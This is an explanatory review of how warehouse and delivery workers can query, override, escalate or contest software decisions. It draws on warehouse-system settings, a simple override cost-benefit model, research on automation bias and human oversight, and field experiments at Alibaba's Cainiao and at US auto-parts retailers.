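# Human ability to query or override automated decisions in warehouse and logistics operations

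## Automated decisions in warehouses and deliveries, and the ways people can challenge them

Warehouses and delivery companies leave many routine decisions to software. It decides how much stock to order, which shelf to put it on, which worker fetches it and by what route, and the order of a driver's deliveries. In some workplaces, software also measures how fast each person works, and managers discipline people based on those measurements. The person carrying out a decision or affected by it can sometimes see that it is wrong, for example because the bin is empty, the pallet is too tall for the shelf, the road is closed, or the worker spent twenty minutes logged as idle mopping up a spill. Some of these people can change the decision on the spot. Others can only report the problem and wait, or have a scanner that accepts only the item on its screen.

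Most instructions on a warehouse floor come from a *warehouse management system*, software that records stock and directs storage, packing and picking, which is collecting goods from the shelves to fill an order. *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025) found such a system in all nine companies it studied in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom. The system combines data on the locations of goods and workers, puts tasks in order and assigns them through a handheld scanner, a headset or a screen. Each scan or confirmation goes back into the system, so the device that directs a picker to a shelf also records how long the trip took.

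Not every warehouse is highly automated. Only three of the warehouses that Zanoni and colleagues studied used robots, and they caution that writing on the subject relies too heavily on pioneers such as Amazon. Examples from Amazon, including the one that follows, may therefore not be typical.

### One order, from purchase to doorstep

Suppose a customer buys a set of dinner plates from Amazon. The first automated decision, stock replenishment, came before the purchase. In an article on its holiday season, Amazon describes forecasting software that covers more than 400 million products a day and decides which of them to stock, in what quantity and at which facility. A planner at a smaller company might review each suggested order before it goes to the supplier, but people can review only a small fraction of the decisions for 400 million products a day.

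The warehouse then has to store the plates. Amazon's software puts fast-selling products at about waist height so that workers bend and reach less, according to *Designed to deliver*, an Amazon promotional page for business customers. Operations researchers call choosing where to store each product the storage location assignment problem. *The Storage Location Assignment and Picker Routing Problem* (2024) combines it with planning the picker's route, since a poor storage place lengthens every later walk to it. But planners may have to choose storage places before they know how the warehouse will group its orders.

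Once a customer has paid, the warehouse has to turn the order into a task for a worker. *Context-Aware Synthesis of Optimization Pipelines for Warehouse Optimization* (Bischoff, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) divides this step into four decisions for warehouses where pickers walk to the shelves. Item assignment selects which location to take an item from if several hold it. Order batching groups orders into one tour, up to the limit of what the picker can carry. Picker routing sets the path, a version of the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest route through a given set of points). Picker scheduling decides who takes each tour and when.

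Companies often make these four decisions separately, because different departments own them or the data for a joint solution are missing, and they use rules of thumb for some. The S-shape, a common routing rule that suits longer pick lists, sends the picker all the way through every aisle that holds an item to pick. Another rule, largest gap, suits short lists and has the picker turn back inside an aisle to skip the longest stretch without a pick. Bischoff and colleagues combined algorithms for these decisions in every valid way, across seven sets of test problems, and got 1,063,044 different procedures. The path on a scanner is therefore one of many possible answers. If it looks odd to a picker, the cause may be the routing rule or an old storage decision rather than a mistake.

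In Amazon's robotic warehouses, shelves are brought to the workers. Central planning software sends a mobile robot to slide under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a workstation. With hundreds of robots on a floor, some block one another, causing congestion and sometimes deadlock, but the worker at the station sees only that a shelf is late. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, models the floor as a network of points where a robot may go forward, turn, load, unload or wait. It calculates the share of travel time lost to this interference as (T – F)/T, where T is the robots' actual travel time and F is the time the same trips would take if robots never got in each other's way. The best of its four models forecast this share 60 seconds ahead with an error of 3.4 percent. The models do not direct the robots, but Amazon hopes to build routing tools on such forecasts.

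Next, Amazon uses a model called the Package Decision Engine to choose the packaging. Cameras photograph and measure each new product, and the model scores the types of packaging using the images, the product's description and customers' reports of damage. A word such as "stoneware" in the description counts in favour of a box over a padded mailer. The plates should therefore get a box, but if the listing is sloppy, a packer holding them may have better information than the model used.

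Other software chooses the carrier by weighing cost against speed. More than twenty machine-learning models plan the van's route and keep recalculating it for traffic and closed roads until the parcel is aboard. The whole sequence depends on a decision about how many people to schedule and where in the building to put them. Warehouse management systems often include, or connect to, programs that forecast labour needs and reassign people as volumes change.

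### Decisions about the workers themselves

The same records are also used in decisions about workers. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. The law professor Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, applies the term to both software that supports a manager's decision and software that makes the decision alone.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research with Amazon warehouse workers, including sixteen interviews and observation of three online communities. A worker's *rate* is the number of units the system records her handling per hour. Members of the online communities said that newly hired pickers were expected to handle over 200 units an hour and that the expectation in peak season was 420. Workers who fall short may be disciplined or dismissed. *Time off task* is Amazon's name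 for time in which the system records no activity by a worker. Neither figure measures effort directly. For example, clearing away empty totes (the crates that hold items) produces no scans, so it can look like idleness unless somebody enters it by hand.

Zanoni and colleagues found that the degree of monitoring varied greatly among the warehouses they studied. One company measured output by team, and workers there reported less stress and more willingness to help each other.

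### What a person can do about a doubtful decision

Talk of "challenging the algorithm" runs together several acts that need separate names.

To *query* a decision is to ask the system or its operators for the reason behind it, or for what would change it. A picker queries a decision when she asks her floor manager why the scanner sends her to the far aisle when the same item is in the next one. Warehouse devices have functions called inquiries. Microsoft's *Set up mobile devices for warehouse work*, the manual for one commercial system, describes one that lets a worker scan an item and see every location that holds it. The picker can use this to check whether the item is in the next aisle, but it returns stock figures and no reason for the instruction.

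To *override* a decision is to replace it with one's own through a permitted action. Microsoft's 2015 software note *Change license plate, split quantity, skip and override location* describes a worker who brings goods to the proposed location and finds that they do not all fit. She puts down what she can, presses "Override Loc.", enters a reason code if she wishes, and either scans another location for the rest or asks the system to suggest one.

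A *deviation* is any departure from what the system prescribed, whether or not it was permitted or recorded. Overrides are only one kind of deviation. A Belgian warehouse worker told Zanoni and colleagues that the system optimised routes for speed and ignored weight, so pickers ended up lifting heavier loads. A picker who quietly collects the heavy cartons first, to put them at the bottom of the stack, deviates from such a route, and the system may record nothing of this except some unusual timings.

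*Escalation* means passing a doubtful decision to a person with more authority or information. SAP's *Configuring Exception Handling*, a lesson on another commercial system, describes a picker who cannot reach a bin and enters a short code on her device. The system can then create a new task at a different bin. The warehouse can also set it to alert someone, start a stock count or close the bin to further picking. Only the alert is escalation, since the other steps can run without anybody looking at the case.

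A worker *contests* a decision about herself, such as a warning or dismissal, when she seeks to have it reversed. For example, she might ask the personnel office to withdraw a warning for a low hourly rate because she spent that hour training a new colleague. Her chances depend on *human review*, in which a person with the authority and information to change an automated decision examines it. A manager who can only repeat the recorded rate to her does not provide human review.

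### From advice to hard enforcement

How much room people have to override a warehouse system's decisions depends largely on its settings. Microsoft's "Pick oldest batch" setting is an unusually clear example. Many goods arrive in dated batches, and a warehouse often wants the oldest to leave first. The setting has three values. On None, the worker may take any batch in the location and gets no message. On Warn, she may still take any batch, but a warning appears if it is not the oldest. On Force, she must take the oldest, and trying to take any other produces an error message. Warn and Force apply the same rule about batches and differ only in how far the employer trusts the worker's reasons for breaking it. Force is a case of *hard enforcement*, in which the software blocks people from departing from its decision rather than only advising them.

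An employer can also allow overrides under certain conditions, which is stricter than a warning but looser than a block. One condition is that the worker enter a reason code. This takes a few seconds and leaves a record that others can learn from, provided the codes match what happens on the floor. SAP advises against offering dozens of codes on a small screen, because workers cannot always tell which one is correct. The employer can also restrict who may override. Microsoft's *Set up mobile device user accounts for workers* describes separate settings for each worker that permit changing the location when picking and when putting goods away, so two people on the same shift can have different powers. A stricter option is to require a supervisor's approval, but in a busy hour the picker may have to wait while her pick rate falls.

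Employers have some reason to be cautious about allowing overrides, because one override can affect much more than the current task. Microsoft describes a worker who is supposed to put goods beside Dock 1 but finds an earlier load still there. If she has permission to change the location and chooses Dock 2, the system redirects all the remaining goods to Dock 2. This saves a lot of waiting if she chose well, but a mistake would affect all of those goods.

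Even hard enforcement covers only what the software checks. A system that requires pickers to scan a shelf label can catch a wrong shelf, but if the system confirms the location automatically, workers can keep deviating from its instructions without overriding anything. The settings can also change. Amazon plans stricter controls on staffing software whose recommendations its managers repeatedly overrode, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which relays reporting by Business Insider.

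### Who can do what

Job titles and permissions differ from site to site, but the usual division of powers looks roughly like this.

| Role | Can usually do | Usually needs someone else to |
|---|---|---|
| Picker | Report an empty or blocked bin; use another location if the account permits it | Change a target or correct an activity record |
| Driver | Report a closed road or failed delivery; vary the order of stops where the company allows it | Change the number of parcels on the route |
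| Floor manager | Move people between areas; approve overrides; raise or drop a warning within company rules | Change how the software calculates staffing or rates |
| Planner | Alter stock orders and transport plans before they go out | Change the forecasting model |
| Engineer | Change rules and settings, or switch a system off | Decide what the company wants the system to achieve |
| Remote operator | Stop, redirect or guide a robot or vehicle from a distance | Clear a physical obstruction |

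People on the warehouse floor can often change a single task, while engineers can change the rule behind every task of that kind. This explains why some Amazon managers who distrusted the staffing software asked engineers to shut it down, as HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* ("Turn it off now and I'll explain") reports.

### Changing the work and contesting a judgement on the worker

Overriding a storage location is very different from contesting a dismissal, even when the same software is involved in both. A worker sent to a full shelf can see that it is full and override the instruction within seconds, while a worker facing dismissal has to argue about past events when the employer holds most of the records. Researchers can compare how long the picker's route and the software's route take, but they have no comparable way to measure whether someone deserved a warning.

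Legal rights to an explanation or human review mostly apply to decisions that affect a person's job, pay or conditions. A picker seldom has a legal right to insist on a different shelf from the one the system assigns, unless safety is at issue. Adams-Prassl concentrates on decisions of the first kind. He proposes that employers tell workers how to request human review of decisions that affect them and how to contest those decisions, and he would ban automated dismissal.

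Operational decisions can also be decisions about workers. A route with many heavy lifts determines how stock moves but can also strain a worker's back, and Adams-Prassl counts decisions that affect health and safety as algorithmic management. Errors in stock records can also count against workers. A British warehouse worker told Zanoni and colleagues that if someone spends 15 or 20 minutes on something other than scanning, managers will ask what the person was doing. If the worker spent that time searching for stock that the system had in the wrong place, the system's error counts against the worker, even if they have permission to pick from another bin.

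Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the problem. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out when an override should improve the result, and experiments to test whether people override in the right cases, though usually on simplified tasks. Operating records cover large numbers of real routes, picks and stock orders, but include only the deviations from its instructions that a system logged. A case study of one company can show why managers resist a piece of software. Workers' own accounts include deviations and failed queries that logs miss, but the samples are small and often self-selected. Accident and injury records are the main evidence on whether people can stop dangerous work and what happens when they cannot. Design research tests whether a query screen or an escalation route works for its users. Statutes and court rulings establish what an employer must provide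 and who is responsible for the outcome, but other evidence is needed to find out whether workers dare to use those rights.

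## Theory: when an override helps and when it harms

The case for letting people override software rests mostly on their local knowledge. A picker can see a crushed carton or a pallet blocking the aisle when the warehouse management system has no record of either, and a driver can see that the customer's gate is locked.

Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, worked out when such knowledge helps. In their model, an algorithm proposes a number, such as a price, and a person sets an upper limit from experience. The lower of the two becomes the decision. If the algorithm keeps approaching the best answer as its data grow, and the person's limit does not improve, the limit usually adds nothing. But the limit can help, even with unlimited data, if the algorithm lacks relevant information, assumes the wrong relationship between quantities, or works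 from contaminated data. All three problems occur in logistics. Route-planning software may have no record of a locked gate. The Belgian system that ignored weight when planning picking routes had the wrong model, and a stock record that shows six items in an empty bin is contaminated data.

People also depart from instructions for reasons that have nothing to do with better information. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reviews research on these reasons, which include a general dislike of algorithms and aims that differ from the system's. Doctors, for example, tend to group similar tasks to avoid the effort of switching, which may make them less productive in the long run. A picker may likewise keep to a familiar route out of habit. But a different aim is not always worse. A picker who leaves the prescribed route to spare her back is considering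 physical strain that the software left out, and whether her override was good depends on whether that strain should count.

### A test for overrides

Suppose the system errs with probability *e*. People override a share *h* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct decisions. A good override gains *G* on average and a bad one loses *L*. For each decision the system makes, the expected gain from good overrides is *ehG* and the expected loss from bad ones is (1 – *e*)*fL*. Overrides pay when the gain is larger than the loss, which is the same as saying:

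*h*/*f* > (1 – *e*)*L* / (*eG*)

The left side measures how well people tell the system's errors from its correct decisions. Someone who overrides at random scores 1. The right side is the score they need, and it rises as the system gets more reliable or as bad overrides do more harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system errs 5% of the time, people override 60% of its errors and 6% of its correct decisions, and *G* equals *L*. In 1,000 decisions the system makes 50 errors, of which people correct 30, and 950 correct decisions, of which they wrongly override 57. The warehouse ends up with 77 wrong decisions (20 errors that people missed and 57 of their own), compared with 50 without overrides. People are ten times as likely to override an error as a correct decision, but to break even they would need to be 19 times as likely. If they still caught 60% of errors, they would have to cut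 *f*, the share of correct decisions they override, from 6% to about 3.2%.

| Error rate | Gain from a good override | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Ratio needed (actual ratio: 10) | Net result per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | *G* = *L* | 30 | 57 | 19 | Loss of 27*L* |
| 1% | *G* = *L* | 6 | about 59 | 99 | Loss of about 53*L* |
| 5% | *G* = 100*L* | 30 | 57 | 0.19 | Gain of 2,943*L* |
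| 1% | *G* = 100*L* | 6 | about 59 | 0.99 | Gain of about 541*L* |

When the error rate falls to 1%, people's judgement is no worse, but they have far fewer errors to find, so the share of overrides that are good falls from about one in three to about one in eleven.

The result reverses if a good override prevents 100 times as much harm as a bad one causes, as it may when someone stops a conveyor that is about to crush a hand. The ratio needed is then below 1, so even random stops would be better on average than none. An employer then does not need to show that workers are good judges before giving them a stop button. But the ratio needed rises as danger becomes rarer, and if only one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, it climbs back to about 100, unless the harm avoided is greater still.

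The test leaves out the time spent checking, which the net gain also has to outweigh. It also treats decisions as separate, which they aren't always. In Microsoft's example, the worker who chose Dock 2 redirected all the remaining goods, which raises both *G* and *L*. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. The same person may be nearly always right about empty bins and no better than chance about next month's demand, so it makes sense to apply the test to each kind of decision separately.

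Whether an override helps may depend on who makes it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release defendants on bail. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. If warehouse workers vary as much, giving each worker separate permissions, as some commercial systems allow, could work better than one rule for everybody.

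People may make bad overrides partly because they do not adjust for how much they know. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people forecasting demand tended to mix their own estimate with the algorithm's in fixed proportions. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they had none. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem.

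### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system without enough independent checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a packer ships a cracked plate because the screen showed no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it, as when a driver takes a van down a road signposted as too narrow. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes. In the test's terms, automation bias lowers *h* and algorithm aversion raises *f*.

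Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks where a person could in principle find out the truth, such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing a patient, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where everybody is sometimes wrong. If the same pattern holds in logistics, pickers should be more likely to follow bad instructions, and planners to change good forecasts.

Time pressure and complex tasks can make over-reliance worse, and so can the way people are paid. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people default to accepting an AI system's recommendation when they have too little incentive to check it, even where their own judgement would have been better. A picker whose rate falls while she investigates an odd instruction has a similarly weak incentive to check. In that study, bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they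 also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks.

### Ironies of automation

The worked example kept *h* and *f* fixed while the system improved, but there are good reasons to think that *h* would fall. The classic source is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about the operators of industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts from the point that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

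Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they look. Skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be clumsy at the controls when an unusual situation calls for more skill than normal. She also lacks a current sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency starts with very little. Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

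Asking a person to check a computer's decisions is also a problem in principle, because a company installs the computer to make those decisions better than a person can. If the computer considers more factors, and faster, the person cannot check its work step by step and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. Her suggestions include regular practice at the controls or on a simulator, automatic systems that fail obviously, and computers that decide by methods a person can follow, even if this makes them less efficient. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

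The argument applies less well to warehouse pickers than to a planner who approves hundreds of suggested orders a day, or a remote operator who watches robots that rarely get stuck. Pickers still handle the goods, so they keep both their skills and their direct view of the shelf.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a result, credited to Singh and colleagues, that puts Bainbridge's last irony into mathematical form. In the model, people gain skill at rate *φ* when they work on a case that the software gets wrong, and lose skill at rate *γ* on cases they leave to the software. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share *γ*/(*φe* + *γ*) of all cases themselves, where *e* is the software's error rate. If *φ* is ten times *γ* (an illustrative figure), that share is 67% when the software errs 5% of the time and 91% when it errs 1% of the time. The share still rises as errors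 become rarer if checking correct answers teaches people something, but less than dealing with failures does.

Paying people to stay alert also gets harder as the automated system improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models workers who check an AI system's output and are paid only according to whether the final result is accurate. If the system errs 1% of the time, a worker who catches every error is only one percentage point more accurate than one who catches none, so an employer can hardly reward the difference. The paper proves that the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero.

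How well people and an AI perform together also depends on how accurately people judge the AI's ability. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who spread limited effort over many projects and put less into each one the more they trust the AI. If they judge its ability correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. Underrating it only slows the gains. These results are theoretical, but they give an employer who upgrades its software a reason to find out what workers think it can do.

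### Levels of automation

Employers can automate some parts of a task and leave others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a system does into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In stock replenishment, for example, scanners might count the stock and software might forecast demand and propose an order, while a planner decides whether to send it.

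When a warehouse moves its "Pick oldest batch" rule from Warn to Force, only the choice of batch becomes more automatic. The system acquires and analyses the same information as before, and the picker still fetches the goods by hand.

Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by its effect on human performance, and then by criteria such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of acting on its decisions. Reliability corresponds to *e* in the override test, and the consequences to *G* and *L*. On these criteria, hard enforcement is most defensible for a reliable rule whose failures are easy to fix. A system that makes rare but dangerous errors may need both a person with the power to stop it and automatic alarms, because Bainbridge's point about attention implies that the person may not notice the danger unaided.

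### Can people provide the oversight that rules expect of them?

Many governments have responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring that a person oversee them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policy documents and argues that people cannot do all that these policies require of them. Some policies restrict only decisions made solely by software, so an organization can comply by having an employee approve everything. Others rely on the discretion of the person making the final decision, but Green cites studies in which people judged algorithms' output poorly and typically made decisions worse when they overrode it. In London, police officers checking matches from a face-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

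Seven of the documents ask for "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means that the person has the authority to disagree, understands the system and considers all the relevant information. Green doubts that this would help much either. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. He concludes that the policies create a false sense of security and shift blame to frontline staff. He would instead require a government agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using an algorithm.

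Green mentions opposing evidence that De-Arteaga and colleagues published two years earlier. They studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool showed staff a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory to investigate unless a supervisor approved an exception. The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the scores, so the researchers could compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

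Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and around 30% of the rest. The results largely supported their decisions, as more than half of the understated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

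So staff detected some errors that nobody had told them about. But they overrode only 43% of the mistaken flags, which is not much higher than the 34% override rate for all flags, though the rate for correct flags alone would be lower than 34%. It is also unclear how many overrides of correct flags were mistakes, since the county expected staff to weigh matters that the score left out. The study is good evidence that people can notice errors, but weaker evidence that their overrides improved the results overall.

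The staff could also consult the call and the original records, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed, advantages that many overseers lack. A picker looking into an empty bin has a comparable source of independent information, but a manager who sees only a worker's recorded rate does not.

Both studies come from outside logistics, and so does most of the evidence that has followed. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial covering 4,681 child-protection cases in another US county. Teams of social workers could consult a similar score for some families and not for others. Children in the families whose score the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score, and their discussion notes suggest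 that it let them concentrate on what it left out, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. In a field experiment on loan applications, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also describes, Wang and colleagues found that people and algorithms together did better than either alone. The gain was larger when evaluators used contradictions in the algorithm's output to decide when to override it.

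Other findings support Green. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which is the opposite of what oversight is for. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She argues that a recommendation protects judges from some of the consequences of a mistake, because they can point to it afterwards. If so, training people to spot errors better would not be enough, because some people follow a system to protect themselves rather than because they believe it.

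Green is probably right that a rule requiring a human in the process achieves little by itself. In the successful cases, people had their own information and were free to use it. An employer can arrange this more easily for some warehouse decisions than for others.

### Recommendations designed for partial compliance

Software designers usually calculate the best plan on the assumption that people will carry it out in full. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this can backfire. In their model, a person follows the recommended plan with probability *θ* at each step and otherwise does what she would have done without the software:

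actual behaviour = *θ* × recommended plan + (1 – *θ*) × usual practice

Following a recommended plan only some of the time can produce a worse result than either following it fully or keeping to usual practice. For example, the software and an experienced picker may each have a sensible route around the building, but switching from one to the other halfway may lead to a dead end. In a numerical example with this structure, usual practice scores 0.50 and the plan scores 0.55 if fully followed, but the score falls to 0.38 if the person complies 80% of the time. Compliance has to exceed 95% before the plan improves on usual practice. The paper proves that for any level of compliance below 100%, there are problems in which the damage is arbitrarily large.

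The remedy is to choose the recommendation that gives the best result at the expected level of compliance. In the example, a plan that also prepares for the person sometimes reverting to habit is worth recommending once compliance passes 90%. Below that, the best advice is to carry on as usual. Planning for deviations takes little extra computation because the problem reduces to a standard one. Alibaba has tried a related idea in its packing operations, and *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) presents an algorithm that learns how often a person complies while making recommendations.

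Partial compliance can also help. When Grand-Clément and Pauphilet changed the example so that the switch led somewhere better than either plan, any compliance rate between 5% and 100% beat both the software and the person. But their basic model does not represent why people deviate. If a picker leaves the route because an aisle is blocked, a system that treats her deviation as random will account for it in planning but won't learn that the aisle is blocked.

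### The measurement problem

To apply the override test, an employer needs to know how often the system errs and how well people spot the errors. Ordinary operations tend to hide both. If people override often, nobody sees how the system's decisions would have turned out in those cases. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses this problem using the example of a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends biopsies. If she overrules it and does no biopsy, she does not find out whether it was right. Even a fully rational supervisor may never learn whether the machine is better than she is, and may keep overruling it from time to time.

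Hard enforcement, by contrast, shows how the system performs when everybody obeys, but it leaves no record of what people knew. A picker who cannot change the location has little reason to report that she would have changed it.

Randomised enforcement can separate the two. Workers enter the override they want and their reason for it. The system then allows a random half of these overrides and enforces its own decision in the other half. Because chance determines which overrides are allowed, the difference in average results between the two halves measures the overrides' average value. In the first row of the table above, where people make 87 overrides per 1,000 decisions, the average loss would be about 0.31*L* per override. The employer would also need to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody questioned, to find the errors that people missed.

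This is harder in practice. Workers may stop entering overrides if the system refuses half of them. One override can also affect other people's tasks, in which case it would be better to randomise whole shifts or areas. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, suggests a variation that leaves people free to decide, which is to assign cases to advisers at random and record both what the algorithm recommended and how each adviser used it. A statistical method in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) needs no enforcement. It groups cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart and tests whether experts' judgements still predict the outcomes within a group. If they do, the judgements contain information that the algorithm's predictions lack, and using them selectively can improve decisions even if the experts do worse than the algorithm on average.

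For some decisions, researchers cannot enforce the algorithm's choice. Grimon and Mills had no group in which the algorithm alone decided, because that would have been neither legal nor practical, so they had to estimate how the algorithm would have performed. The same limit applies to safety stops, because an employer cannot reasonably make half of the workers who report a dangerous machine keep it running.

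## Experiments with workers and managers who may depart from the system

A handful of companies have let researchers randomly assign orders, products or workers to different rules. Only some of these experiments compare people who may override a system with people who may not. Others vary the instruction itself, who appears to issue it, or how many options the worker gets, so they test something slightly different.

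### Packers who take a bigger box

The largest of these experiments took place at Cainiao, the logistics division of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Its software tells packers which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box. Larger boxes use more material, and switching takes time.

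Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure. In an *information deviation*, the packer has information that the algorithm lacks, and so has a better solution. For example, the packer may know that a folded blanket squashes flat and fits a smaller box, while the stock record gives only its folded size. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer dislikes the instruction, cannot carry it out exactly or chooses not to. If eight items fit the prescribed box only when one stands on its edge, a packer in a hurry may use the next size up.

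After an information deviation, an employer should find out what the packer knew and correct the record, while after a complexity deviation it should probably make the instruction easier to follow. If the log shows only which box the packer used, the employer may not be able to tell which kind of deviation occurred.

The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages packers were most likely to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those targeted packages in advance. They tested this from 27 August to 9 September 2018 on 782,360 packages handled by 757 workers, randomly assigning each order to the new algorithm or the old one. The new algorithm cut switching on targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and their average packing time by 4.5%. Another summary of the trial by Sun and colleagues gives the switching rates as 30.1% and 24.5%, almost the same drop.

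These rates are about five times the 5.8% mentioned earlier because they cover only packages that the model predicted were likely to be switched, whereas the 5.8% covers all packages. If the overall rate was similar during the trial, targeted packages made up at most about a fifth of the total. A 4.5% saving in packing time on a fifth of packages is about 0.9% of all packing time, unless those packages take unusually long. Small savings still add up at Alibaba's scale, and Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, put the possible saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

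The packing time is better evidence of an improvement than the fall in switching. If the software prescribes the larger box a packer would have taken anyway, deviations fall by definition, even though the order leaves in the same box. Random assignment also deals with a problem in comparing switched packages with the rest, because awkward orders probably take longer to pack whether or not anyone changes the box.

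Packers in both groups were free to switch, so the trial measured the benefit of planning for deviations, much as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend in theory. It did not test whether Alibaba would gain or lose by forbidding deviations.

### Merchants who overrule a stock system

An American experiment came closer to testing the power to override. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose software flagged products for removal from particular stores. Merchants, the staff responsible for a range of products, could overrule the software and keep a product on the shelf. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchant's decision in the other 85%. The researchers then compared profits, taking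 into account the cost of holding stock.

On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Merchants lost money by keeping parts whose sales had levelled off or were declining, but made money on parts whose sales were still growing. In most of the robustness checks, the gain on a growing product was around three times the loss on an older one, but the gains on growing products did not make up for the losses on all the others.

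This pattern fits the override test. The software has little sales data on a new part, so it probably errs more often, while a merchant may know that the car the part fits is selling well. For an old part the software has years of data, and the merchant may add little except reluctance to drop a familiar product. The experiment shows where overrides helped but not what the merchants were thinking. It also covered only one kind of decision, and merchants who are too slow to drop products might still be good at choosing new ones.

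Five years later, two of the same researchers and a third found the opposite average result. In Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), merchants at a chain selling spare car parts reviewed the demand forecasts for some products and could change them before an inventory algorithm used them to make stock decisions. The other products were fully automated. Letting merchants adjust the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average.

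The 24 merchants changed the forecast for about four in five established products, by 13% to 17% on average, but most of the changes made little difference. Kesavan and colleagues divided the 17,476 products into ten equal groups by their gross margin in the previous year. The top group produced about two-thirds of the net gain, and the top three produced slightly more than all of it. In two of the lower groups, the merchants' changes clearly reduced profit. The company could therefore have kept the whole gain and saved the merchants a lot of time by asking them to review only the top three groups.

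Merchants again did especially well on growing products, where their changes cut the average squared forecast error from about 6.0 to 2.4 on the researchers' scale. For established products, the error hardly changed.

The researchers also worked out how much a merchant has to know before her changes help. Let *ε* be the error in the algorithm's forecast and *η* the change that the merchant makes. The variance of the error after her change is

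var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2cov(*ε*, *η*)

The second term on the right is the noise she adds by intervening. The third is negative if she tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Her changes make the forecasts less noisy only if cov(*ε*, *η*) is below –½var(*η*). A merchant with private information can therefore still make the forecasts worse if her changes are too large or too erratic for what she knows. In the experiment, the merchants' changes added about 2,361 units of variance and removed about 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,768.

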